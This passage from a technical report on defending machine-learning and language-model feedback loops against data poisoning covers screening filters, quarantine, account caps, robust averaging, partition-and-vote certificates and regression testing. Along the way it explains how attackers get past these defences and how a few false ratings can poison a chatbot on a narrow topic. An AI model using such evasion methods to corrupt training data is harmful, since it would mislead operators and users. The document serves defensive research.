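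Both methods establish whether a verdict is true, so they don't help against clean-label poisoning. Suciu and colleagues tested this with a detector of malicious Android apps. Their simulated attacker wanted the detector to accept one particular malicious app. The attacker took harmless apps and gave each about ten of that app's features, such as the permissions it requests, so that the detector would learn to associate those features with harmless software. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, provided the labels. Of 11,847 modified apps whose originals it still labeled harmless, 10,536 (89%) kept the harmless label. Those labels were presumably correct, because requesting an extra permission does not make an app malicious, so a second reviewer would have agreed with them.

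Other checks compare each record with the rest of the data. The 2024 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* covers filters that learn a boundary between normal and malicious records. Training these filters requires labelled examples of past attacks, which many operators lack. Other filters, such as outlier filters and loss filters, don't need these examples.

An outlier filter turns each record into a list of numbers, such as a payment's amount, its hour and its distance from the customer's home. It then finds the centre of the records with the same label, measures how far each record lies from that centre, and removes the furthest few per cent. A variant instead removes records that are far from their nearest neighbours.

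A loss filter compares a record's label with a model's prediction. The operator trains a model on all the data, calculates the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on every record, removes the records with the highest losses and trains again. For example, if the model gives a payment a 95% chance of being fraud and the analyst labels it "fraud", the loss is 0.05. If the analyst labels it "not fraud", the loss is 3.0, and the filter will probably remove the record. Both kinds of filter take little compute, since one pass over the data or one extra training run covers every record.

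These filters share a weakness because the data they use to define "normal" includes the poison. A large enough group of false records shifts the centre towards itself and trains the first model to predict its labels. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that exploit this. They used optimisation to find the records that would do the most damage while still passing the filters. They also placed false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and a nearest-neighbour filter would not remove it.

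When false records made up only 3% of the training data, the error rate of a spam filter for Enron's email rose from 3% to 24%. The error rate of a model that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative rose from 12% to 29%. The attacker could see the clean training data and the test data, so it could place false records much more precisely than someone with only a feedback button. Even so, the results show that a screening method's success against older attacks does not prove it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

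In an earlier paper, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, the same three researchers (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculated approximate upper limits on the loss that a broad family of attacks could cause when the defender removes outliers before training. An operator can use such a limit to judge a filter against attacks that nobody has tried yet. But a limit on average loss gives little protection against a targeted attack, which does its damage in a small group of cases.

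Targeted attacks are hard for these filters to detect. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) explains that targeted poison can be inconspicuous, and that two records can look alike yet push a model's weights in quite different directions. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that the filters can also flag harmless outliers, because they measure only how unusual a record is, not which predictions it affects.

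### Filtering preference data

Loss filters are also harder to apply to ratings of a language model's answers. With DPO, every pair starts with the same loss of 0.693, whether it is honest or false, so the filter cannot use the starting loss to tell them apart.

An operator could get around this by training first on a small set of trusted pairs. If this training shifts the probabilities as far as in the earlier DPO example, a new pair that agrees with the trusted ones has a loss of 0.626 and one that contradicts them has a loss of 0.765, so the filter can separate them. But if the trusted pairs contain nothing about an airline's refund policy, false and honest pairs about that policy may both stay close to 0.693. A user's correction of something the trusted set got wrong would also have a high loss, even though the operator hoped to learn from such corrections.

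Recent experiments on feedback do not show how much filtering would help against false ratings. Hillel and colleagues measured the damage without any screening. Jin and colleagues used a filter that discards poor rewrites, but a fluent false statement might score well on quality. The detector in *Rapid Poison* looked for hidden instructions, which a false thumbs-up need not contain. The high success rates from spam experiments are a poor guide to what a filter will catch until an operator has tested it with false ratings in its own data.

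### The effect on the model

The most direct check measures how training on a record changes the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* and called it Reject on Negative Impact. SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam, and they wanted to protect it from junk mail padded with ordinary words. The check has five steps.

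1. Draw 20 emails at random from the mail already collected, and train a small filter on them.
2. Train a second filter on the same 20 emails plus the candidate email.
3. Run both filters on 50 emails with known labels, and count the mistakes each one makes.
4. Repeat this for five random draws, and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter substantially worse.

The training set is small on purpose. One email among 21 can visibly change the filter, while one among 10,000 would hardly matter.

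The team tried the check on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the attack, with 15 repetitions of each. About half of the 50 test emails were legitimate. Adding an attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while adding an ordinary spam email made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. Any limit between these two numbers catches every attack email and rejects no ordinary one.

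Nelson and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the sample is too small to show that there are no false rejections. With none found among 120 emails, the true rate could still be up to about 2.5%, or 2,500 wrongly rejected records in 100,000. The attack emails were also very conspicuous. In one version, each email contained 90,000 words, and when such emails made up 2% of the messages, they held 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A length limit would easily have stopped them, although the team expected that attackers could adapt to it.

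Checking every record this way takes a lot of computing because, as Suciu and colleagues note, the number of models to train grows in proportion to the number of records. SpamBayes trains quickly because it learns by counting words. But if fine-tuning a language model on a small set took ten minutes, checking 10,000 candidates with five runs each would take 347 days of computing, even if the operator reused the five baseline models. The results also depend on how the operator draws the small training sets, according to *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*.

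The check can also miss records that are harmful only in combination. Suppose a bank alerts on scores above 0.80, and a known fraud in its trusted data scores 0.84. Each false record in a group of 30 lowers that score by 0.002. Adding one record lowers the score to 0.838, which still triggers an alert, so the number of mistakes stays the same and the record passes. Tested one at a time, all 30 pass, but together they lower the score to 0.78 and the model misses the fraud. The bank could test records in groups, which would also take fewer tests, but it would first have to guess which records belong together. If it groups them by account, the attacker can submit each record from a different account.

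The check also doesn't measure harm to cases missing from the trusted data. In one example of what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, a dishonest contractor sends spam containing the names of a rival firm, its products and its employees, so that the filter will block the rival's bid. The bid has not arrived yet, so the 50 test emails include nothing like it, and the check could not tell these attack emails from ordinary spam. In one experiment, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each of 20 target emails changed how the filter classified 60% of those emails.

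An attacker can run the check in advance, as Suciu and colleagues did in StingRay, the attack behind their modified Android apps. StingRay estimates how much each false record harms a model that the attacker has trained, and discards those that do too much harm. The remaining records do little harm individually but work as a group. For the Android detector, the attacker could use at most 425 of them, or 0.5% of the training set. Suciu and colleagues report that StingRay bypasses existing defences against poisoning.

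A targeted version of the check measures only a record's effect on one chosen case. It can help find the records behind a known error, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* points out that the defender has to know which case the attacker is targeting. The defender can rarely know this before an attack succeeds.

Outdated trusted data can also cause the check to reject good records. If criminals start to imitate ordinary furniture purchases, the first correctly labelled examples may make the model misjudge some older, legitimate purchases in the trusted data. The check would then reject those examples as harmful, and the model would not learn to detect the new fraud. The trusted data therefore needs to be updated regularly with recent cases, chosen and labelled by people who did not send the signals being tested.

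### Why most flagged signals are honest

When false signals are rare, even a good filter flags more honest signals than false ones. Suppose 500 of 100,000 signals are false, and a filter catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 4% of the honest ones, which is close to what Huang and colleagues measured for their injection detector. The filter would flag 450 false signals and 3,980 honest ones.

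| | False signals | Honest signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 3,980 | 4,430 |
| Passed | 50 | 95,520 | 95,570 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only about 10% of the flagged signals are false, so an operator who deleted them all would lose nearly nine honest signals for every false one removed. The 50 false signals that pass may still be enough for an attacker with a narrow target. An attacker who knows the filter's miss rate could also send 5,000 false signals to get 500 through, though that many would be easier to notice in a batch check.

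A second test makes the flags more reliable. If its error rates are the same and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag 405 of the 450 false signals again, but only about 159 of the 3,980 honest ones. About 72% of the signals that fail both tests are then false. But the operator also releases 45 false signals that the first test had caught, so 95 get through in total. Two tests that both look for unusual records would improve reliability much less, because they would tend to flag the same honest users.

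Batch checks help find groups in which false signals are common. In the earlier airline example, 60 of the 100 ratings about a refund policy were false. If the filter worked equally well there, it would flag 54 false ratings and one or two honest ones, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. An operator can therefore reasonably act on a flag in a suspicious group, even if the same flag would be weak evidence elsewhere.

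### Quarantine

Filters are more likely to flag some honest signals than others. A true near miss is suspicious on almost every measure because it records a case that the model doesn't understand. For example, a clerk stopped a large transfer to a swindler after the fraud model had approved it. An outlier filter may flag the clerk's report because the transfer was unusual. The report also has a high loss because the model considered the transfer safe. No other employee reported anything similar, and the trusted data may contain no fraud of that kind.

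Averages hide this loss. Suppose 200 of the 99,500 honest signals are near misses, and the filter flags half of them. Deleting those 100 removes only 0.1% of the data, and the filter's overall false-flag rate can still be 4%, but the system loses half its evidence about frauds it fails to catch. People who write in a less common language or use the system for unusual work could lose their influence in the same way.

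Quarantine means keeping a flagged signal out of training while storing it with the reason for the flag. For example, a bank that quarantines a clerk's report of a fraudulent transfer can release it when the police confirm the fraud, when an independent reviewer agrees, or when unconnected branches report similar transfers. If the bank had deleted the report, it could not use it once that evidence arrived. The operator can also review a random sample of quarantined signals to estimate how often the filter flags signals wrongly. If investigators identify an attacker's account, they can search the quarantine for other signals from it.

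Deletion can also directly help an attacker. Someone who wants to hide complaints about a scam hotel could send crude fake complaints from hundreds of new accounts. If the operator responds by deleting every recent complaint about the hotel, the honest ones disappear too. If the operator quarantines the complaints instead, a reviewer can still separate the honest ones from the fakes.

Quarantining signals is little better than deleting them if nobody reviews them. At 300 a day, a ten-person team would need about 15 days to review the 4,430 flagged signals, and more would arrive in the meantime. Reviewing them in groups is faster, since one decision about a network of fake accounts can settle hundreds of signals. Signals that report possible harm should be reviewed first and should also go straight to the people who handle incidents. The bank can block the swindler's account today, even if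 it needs another month to decide whether the model should learn from the clerk's report.

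## Limiting how far any one source can move the system

Some false signals will get through any screening, but an operator can reduce the damage by limiting how much any one source counts. This works even when nobody can tell false signals from honest ones, because the limit applies to both. It also protects against accidents, such as a partner's faulty script sending the same complaint 10,000 times.

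### Caps per account

If honest users send 2,000 signals in a week and one account sends 500 false ones, that account supplies 20% of the data. If the operator counts at most five signals per account, and no honest user sends more than five, the attacker's share falls to 5 in 2,005, or about 0.25%. But the attacker can get back to 20% by opening 100 accounts and sending five signals from each.

A cap is therefore worth only what an account costs. To supply a share s of the data alongside n honest signals, an attacker needs sn/(1 − s) false ones. If the cap is c signals per account and each account costs a, the attack costs

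(a/c) × sn/(1 − s).

If accounts cost one euro each, an attacker can buy a 20% share of the corrections for 100 euros. Lowering the cap from five corrections per account to one raises the price to 500 euros. Free email accounts were cheap enough for spammers to use thousands of them against Gmail, but an account that requires a bank's identity check costs far more. Checking for linked accounts raises the price further, because the attacker has to make each account behave independently.

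In this formula, n is the number of honest signals on the attacker's topic. In the airline example, 60 false ratings outweighed 40 honest ones, so with a cap of five the attacker would need only 12 accounts. A separate cap of one rating per account on each topic would raise that to 60 accounts, and few honest users would notice the cap.

Caps also discard honest evidence. In the study of kidney alerts, a small group of prescribers triggered almost half of them, and a low cap would remove most of what those prescribers reported. The operator can instead keep all of an account's signals and reduce their weights. If an account sends 500 signals and each counts as one hundredth, the account has the influence of five full signals. If the system can keep only five, it should pick them at random, because otherwise the sender can put the most damaging ones first.

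A cap does little against a bribed analyst, because an analyst's job is to decide many cases. Random assignment works better. If a bank has 20 analysts with equal caseloads and assigns alerts at random, one bribed analyst sees only about 5% of the alerts that a fraud ring triggers.

### Weights based on a track record

An operator can also give more weight to people who have been right before. One formula sets a person's weight to (correct + 1)/(checked + 2), where "checked" is the number of their signals that someone has independently checked and "correct" is the number of those that were right. A new account starts at 0.50, and an account with 98 correct signals out of 98 checked has a weight of 0.99.

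An attacker can exploit this by behaving well until the account has earned trust. Suppose the account with the perfect record sends 50 false signals and reviewers check one in ten. They find five errors, but the weight falls only to 99/105, or 0.94. Counting only the latest 20 checks would lower it to 0.73. The attacker can also earn trust on easy cases, for example by correctly confirming dozens of coffee purchases before lying about one large transfer. Separate weights for each kind of case make it harder to use trust earned on easy cases this way.

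Giving new accounts almost no weight makes fake accounts less useful, but it makes a hacked or purchased account with a long history more valuable. With the formula above, a trusted account counts at most twice as much as a new one, so an attacker gains little by stealing it.

Track records also need to be checked against evidence that doesn't come from other users. If the system measures accuracy by agreement with other users, coordinated accounts can make each other look accurate. The system would also give less weight to a clerk who reports a new kind of fraud, because nobody else has seen it yet.

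A system can weight feedback by the kind of evidence as well as by who gave it. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a memory of past software fixes that coding agents can consult. The system converts every piece of feedback into a reward between −1 and 1. A fix that later proves to work earns 1, while a suggestion that a developer merely accepts earns 0.35. A neutral comment earns 0 and does not affect learning. Someone who can only click "accept" therefore needs about three clicks to match one verified fix.

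### Medians and trimmed means

When honest sources should roughly agree on a number, the operator can ignore extremes when combining their answers. Suppose 11 branches of a bank each estimate the best alert threshold. Nine honest branches report values from 0.78 to 0.82, with an average of 0.80, and two compromised branches report 1.00. The ordinary mean rises to 0.836. A trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest values before averaging, gives 0.804. The median, the middle value, stays at 0.80.

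The compromised branches can do better by staying within the honest range. If both report 0.82, no value looks extreme, but the trimmed mean is still 0.804. If the branches start from the common threshold each month and the attacker repeats these reports, the threshold could rise by almost 0.05 in a year. Once compromised sources outnumber honest ones, the attacker controls the median too.

Researchers have designed attacks specifically to defeat robust averages. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tests a defence for search systems whose computers exchange model updates against four attacks. Two of them, "Little Is Enough" and "Inner Product Manipulation", are standard attacks of this kind, and the second gives the victim an update that opposes the direction of honest learning. The team also wrote an adaptive attack against its own defence. An operator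 who tests a robust average only against extreme values will overestimate its protection.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the median is the majority verdict, so the minority has no effect. This handles near misses poorly, because one branch that caught a new fraud would be outvoted by ten that missed it.

A majority can, however, restrict how much information ratings pass to a model. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, propose a method in which users compare two versions of a language model and the training algorithm learns only which version won. An attacker who swings a close vote can choose between two versions that the algorithm proposed, but cannot write a new one. In a simplified setting with b rounds of voting, s independent preferences per round and at most m false ones in each, they prove that the chance of the attack changing the final model is at most

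b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

With ten rounds, a million preferences per round and ten false ones, the limit is about 8%. Labiad and colleagues' experiments used a few hundred evaluations, and with 300 rounds the same formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 8% again would take 900 million preferences per round. The method improved two models' results on mathematics problems, but its guarantee against poisoning is useful only for very large services or very few updates.

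### Limits on each update

The operator can also limit how far a threshold or model may move in one update, whoever sent the signals. Under the bank's threshold rule, enough false overrides could raise the threshold from 0.80 to 1.00 in about 40 days. If the bank allows a rise of at most 0.01 a month, the same attack takes at least 20 months, and staff have many more chances to notice it.

A patient attacker can keep moving the threshold a little with each update, so the bank also needs a limit on the total change. For example, it could keep the threshold within 0.03 of the value it last set using independently checked cases. It should also limit the change over a fixed period, such as a day, because a model that updates every five hours updates nearly five times a day, and a limit of 0.01 per update would allow a change of almost 0.05 a day.

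Slow updates delay the system's response to real changes. If a new kind of fraud appears, the bank may need to lower its threshold at once. It could let the threshold fall faster than it rises, but an attacker who wants to swamp the analysts with false alarms would then try to push it down.

Iscan's system ranks stored fixes with a fixed formula, then adds a learned adjustment to each score, clipped at a set maximum. The adjustments alone therefore cannot reverse the order of two fixes whose starting scores differ by more than twice that maximum, though they can reorder fixes with closer scores. However, the formula also uses past feedback, such as how often developers rejected a fix, so false feedback can shift the starting scores too. For now the adjustments run in shadow mode, where the system records what they would have done without applying them. Accuracy on 200 test cases was 80% with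 or without the adjustments, so the test did not show any benefit from the learning.

Developers commonly limit changes to model weights with gradient clipping, which caps the combined effect of each batch of records. One extreme record can still dominate its batch, so a stricter version caps each record's effect separately. Even then, 30 ordinary-looking false ratings can all push the weights in the same direction. Capping changes to the weights also limits changes in behaviour only imprecisely, since a small change in weights may be enough to alter answers on one narrow topic.

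### Partition and vote

An operator can't use any of these limits to work out how many false records it would take to change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a three-step method for doing so.

1. A fixed function turns the content of each record into a number, which assigns the record to one of k groups.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each group.
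3. All k models vote on each new case, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each record's group depends only on the record itself, so adding one record cannot move another to a different group. Levine and Feizi also sort the records and fix the random choices made in training, so that the same group always produces the same model. An inserted record therefore changes only one model and at most one vote.

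Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a payment is fraud. In the worst case, each false record turns one "fraud" vote into a "not fraud" vote. Nine false records would change the count to 26 to 24, so the answer would still be "fraud". A tenth could produce a tie. In general, r inserted or deleted records cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than 2r votes. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one record and inserting another.

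This guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, holds whatever the false records contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the attacker's trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data.

Training each model on only a small part of the data lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi measured this on two public image collections. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

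| Images | Models | Average records per model | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |

A model can learn to read digits from a few dozen examples, so splitting the data does little harm there. Photographs are harder to learn. Nine records out of 50,000 is only 0.018%. Adding models made the result worse because weaker models agreed less often.

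Prediction takes the most computing, because every model must run for every prediction. Training takes less, since each model has little data to process. The 50 photograph models took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that partition and vote can mean storing and running thousands of models, and may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier would. That paper and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead calculate how far poisoned data could shift the training of a single model, but the 2024 paper acknowledges that partition and vote can handle larger models than its own method can.

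*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if its models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, the way to tolerate more poisoned data is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

An operator can tolerate many more false records if the attacker controls only the verdicts. Levine and Feizi's second version trains every model on all the images but only on its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, it reached 89.02% accuracy on the photographs and tolerated 392 false labels. This version applies to a bribed analyst who misjudges genuine payments, but not to a fraud ring that makes its own payments, because the ring also controls the inputs.

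To use this method in a feedback loop, the operator needs to assign whole accounts to groups. If the operator assigns individual records instead, one account with 500 signals can reach all 50 models. Assigning whole accounts limits those signals to one model, so the certificate can count hostile accounts rather than hostile records. A 35 to 15 vote then withstands nine hostile accounts, however many signals each one sends.

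Repeated updates create another problem. If all 50 models restart from one shared version each week, they all inherit any poisoning in that version. The operator can keep 50 separate lines of models instead, but then the limit of nine records applies to the whole period since the last clean start and does not reset each week. Narrow topics also remain exposed, because a certificate based on 50 models can never cover more than 25 records. It could not cover the 60 false ratings about the airline.

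### Voting between language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow, so an early change can alter the rest of an answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, let the models vote on each token in turn. Their method certifies stability, which means that poison cannot change any token in a given stretch of text, and validity, which means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output, even if the wording changes in harmless ways.

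Their largest test was of agents that choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The theoretical maximum was 250, so nearly all the models must have agreed.

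The 500 models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees that poison won't change the choice, but not that the choice is correct. Running the models one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker say that running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but this would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made responses about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

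The results were weaker for preference tuning, which is closer to learning from ratings. This experiment used a public set of preference pairs, divided into 20 groups, and three models with one to four billion weights. Standard voting guaranteed that an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer would stay the same if one record was changed, and less than one token if nine were. Adding a run-off between the leading candidates raised these averages to about eight tokens and about one. Guaranteeing a few words is enough to protect the start of a refusal, but not the facts later in an answer.

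Voting did better against an actual attack. The team poisoned 10% of the preference pairs with an existing attack aimed at subjects such as Tesla and immigration. Voting lowered the attack's success rate in every comparison. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against one model trained on all the data and 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models. This suggests that the certificates understate the protection. However, the attack was not designed to defeat voting, and one that was might succeed more often.

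### An attacker who watches the model learn

The certificates for voting compare two training sets that differ in a limited number of records, but in a live loop, an attacker can choose each false signal after seeing the latest version of the model. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) explains one reason older proofs fail in this setting. Those proofs replay the honest examples in a random order while keeping the false ones fixed, but an adaptive attacker would have sent different false examples if the honest ones had arrived in another order. The paper develops a new proof for systems that may decline to answer.

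In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) certify an upper limit on the average harm such an attacker can cause over the long run, usually measured as the model's loss. Their system updates after every record, and each record has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker. The attacker knows the update rule, the current weights and everything that has happened so far, and may send any record within a permitted set, such as values in the normal range.

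Nobody can test every possible strategy, so the proof uses a kind of bookkeeping. Let θ be the current weights, θ′ the weights after the next update and ℓ(θ) the current loss. Choose any function λ that gives each possible set of weights a number, and find the largest value that

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

can take for any weights and any permitted false record. E denotes the average over chance. When the values for a long run of updates are added up, the λ terms cancel, because the weights after one update are the weights before the next. The average loss therefore cannot exceed that largest value. Every λ gives a valid limit, but a good choice gives a lower one.

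For example, suppose a system estimates a number, honest records are always 0, and the attacker can send anything from −1 to 1. Each update moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the new record, and the loss is the estimate's distance from 0. Choosing λ(θ) = |θ|/η makes the expression at most ε. If 5% of records come from the attacker, the average error can't exceed 0.05, however closely the attacker watches the system. The attacker can reach that limit by sending 1 every time.

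The step size η does not affect the long-run error, though smaller steps make the estimate fluctuate less. In this example, a smaller step gives the operator more time to notice a persistent attack, but only a smaller ε or a narrower permitted range reduces the eventual damage. Caps and account costs help keep ε small.

Bose and colleagues derived certificates for estimating averages in several dimensions and for linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add the results. They used the certificates to choose safer settings by minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified worst-case loss. They did this tuning on related tasks. For example, before training a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they tuned its settings on pairs such as 4 and 9. They computed certificates for poisoning rates of 1% to 5% and tried three kinds of attack, all of which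 did less damage than the certified limit.

They then applied the method to a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a language model's answers. They used HelpSteer, a public collection of prompts and responses scored from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. BERT, an older language model, converted each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The team reduced each list to its values along the 30 directions in which the lists varied most, then added a constant. The reward was a weighted sum of these 31 numbers. The team rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1 and tested helpfulness and correctness separately.

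The search for safe settings was similar to the one for images, which covered learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.005 and penalties on large weights from 0.003 to 0.06. Poor settings left the reward model vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, and better ones lowered the certified loss. Bose and colleagues show these losses only in graphs, without stating the values. The experiment therefore supports considering a certificate when choosing settings, but it does not give a figure for how much damage a given share of false ratings would do.

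The models are also far simpler than those in use. A reward model with 31 weights can't capture much of what makes an answer good, and the certificate does not extend to a language model trained on its rewards. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. They also assume the attacker has a fixed chance of supplying each record, but a real attacker could save up false ratings and send them just before a release.

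*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who can choose when to attack. It proves that a system that verifies each task against the previous one can still converge, as long as the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total. Ten attacks in the first 100 tasks and 100 in the first 10,000 would fit that pattern, but poisoning one task in ten indefinitely would not.

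## Testing each update before and after release

Screening and limits on influence make a harmful update less likely, but they don't show whether a particular update is harmful. To find out, the operator can use a regression guardrail, which means running the new version on cases with known answers and refusing to release it if it does worse than a stated limit. Some failures appear only in real use, so the operator also has to keep measuring performance after release and be ready to go back to the old version.

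### What a guardrail needs

The feedback loop must not be able to write to the held-out set. If a bank uses its analysts' verdicts both to train the fraud model and to test it, a bribed analyst's false verdicts enter both sets, and the model passes the test by repeating them. To avoid this, the bank can have the test cases labeled by people who don't handle its daily alerts, and store the cases where neither the training software nor the analysts can change them.

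A held-out set becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between versions. Suppose an engineer tests ten equally good candidates on 10,000 cases and picks the one with the highest score. If their true accuracy is 95% and luck affects each candidate independently, the winner's score will be about 0.3 points too high on average. A system that updates five times a day makes about 150 release decisions a month, so its operator should regularly replace some of the test cases.

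The operator should also set the limits before seeing any results, because a team that has worked on an update for weeks can persuade itself that a small drop in the score doesn't matter. A bank might decide to block any update that lowers the overall score by more than half a point or approves a payment from its list of past frauds.

That list should grow with every incident. When the clerk stops the transfer to the swindler, the bank can make the case a permanent test and add variants with different amounts and accounts, because a model might memorise the original. But attackers can fake incident reports, as they can other operational signals. If a fraud ring convinces the bank that the model wrongly blocked an innocent payment, and the bank adds it to the tests, every later version will have to approve similar payments to pass. Someone independent should therefore confirm each incident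 before it becomes a test.

### Why an overall score can hide a failure

Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, and one request in 1,000 concerns a small airline's refund policy. False ratings then reduce its accuracy on those requests from 95% to 5%, while nothing else changes.

| Test | Old version | New version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random requests | 95.00% | 94.91% | 0.22 points |
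| 100 refund questions | 95% | 5% | 2.2 points |

A 90-point fall in accuracy on 0.1% of the traffic lowers overall accuracy by only 0.09 points. That is less than half the standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's score and the true accuracy. A random sample of 10,000 requests contains about ten refund questions, so the update adds about nine errors to the 500 that the chatbot makes anyway. The operator would need about 930,000 random requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by comparing overall scores, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each version on 100 refund questions would reveal the fall at once, and even ten would probably be enough. General tests have the same weakness as random samples, and the poisoned model that Hillel and colleagues trained kept its score on them.

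The operator can learn more by running both versions on the same cases and listing those where the result changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If an update causes 240 positive and 200 negative flips in 10,000 cases, accuracy rises by 0.4 points, but the overall score doesn't show the 200 new errors. The nine refund failures would stand out if the operator grouped the negative flips by topic, but they would be hard to spot in an unsorted list.

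A limit of zero flips would block almost every update, because *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips are common even after very slight changes to how a language model is trained. Some flips also happen by chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) studied two upgrades of open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each version every question ten times. The upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. Over half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show a reliable change, but of the rest, the new version did better on 34% and worse on 28%. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics, and Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of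 those that hadn't. An operator who limits the number of flips should therefore run important cases several times.

Flip counts miss some changes. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes cases in which both versions are wrong but give different answers, which can upset users who expected the old behaviour. A more serious omission for security is cases that the new version still gets right but that attackers can now manipulate more easily. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats these cases as a separate kind of regression. A fraud test should therefore include altered versions of known frauds, such as the same theft split into smaller payments.

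Testing many slices takes many labelled cases and produces false alarms. Covering 1,000 slices with 100 cases each requires 100,000 cases. If true accuracy is still 95% everywhere, about 11 slices will score below 90% by chance. Flagging only slices that score below 85% would cause a false alarm in only about one update in 27 and still catch the fall to 5%, but it would usually miss a fall to 90%. The operator can set tighter limits for the few slices where errors do the most harm and test those slices with more cases.

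### Searching for a slice that nobody thought of

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks written by people can test only for risks that somebody has already thought of. The refund questions have the same limit, so an attacker can pick a slice that the operator has never tested.

But the attacker has to send signals about that slice, so the new training data is a good place to start. The operator can group the data by topic, customer and format, find the groups that have grown most since the last update, and write test cases for those. If an airline's refund policy normally gets 40 ratings a month and now has 100, the topic is worth testing even if every rating passed screening. Grouping by topic alone isn't enough, because an attack can also target a format. For example, the attack that made a safety classifier block harmless JSON could have used requests on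 many subjects.

The operator can also compare the old and new versions on live inputs. In shadow mode, the old version answers the user while the new one answers the same request in the background. Suppose the operator does this with 100,000 requests, 100 of them about refunds, and the versions differ on about 2% of answers overall but about 90% of the refund answers. About 2,000 answers will differ in total, but refunds will stand out as a topic, even though nobody has labelled any answers or written a test for it. Reviewers can then check a few of the changed answers to see which version was right.

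This works best when the system chooses between a few answers, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". Two versions of a chatbot nearly always word their answers differently, so the operator needs a way to pick out the differences that matter. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model described the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence. They then checked these summaries on 500 further prompts.

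One test compared a model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice using other researchers' methods. The comparison revealed that the copy gave harmful advice, although this difference appeared in only 17 of the further prompts (3.4%). The method also found an undocumented change in a preview version of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But it failed to find another fine-tuned model's hidden assumption that the user was female. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit this assumption.

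A narrow attack would probably escape detection in the same way. If refund questions make up 0.1% of the traffic, 1,000 random prompts contain one on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Kempf and colleagues note that operators can choose prompts that target the behaviour they worry about, but this again requires knowing which behaviour to test for. The researchers don't consider the method ready to be a safety audit on its own.

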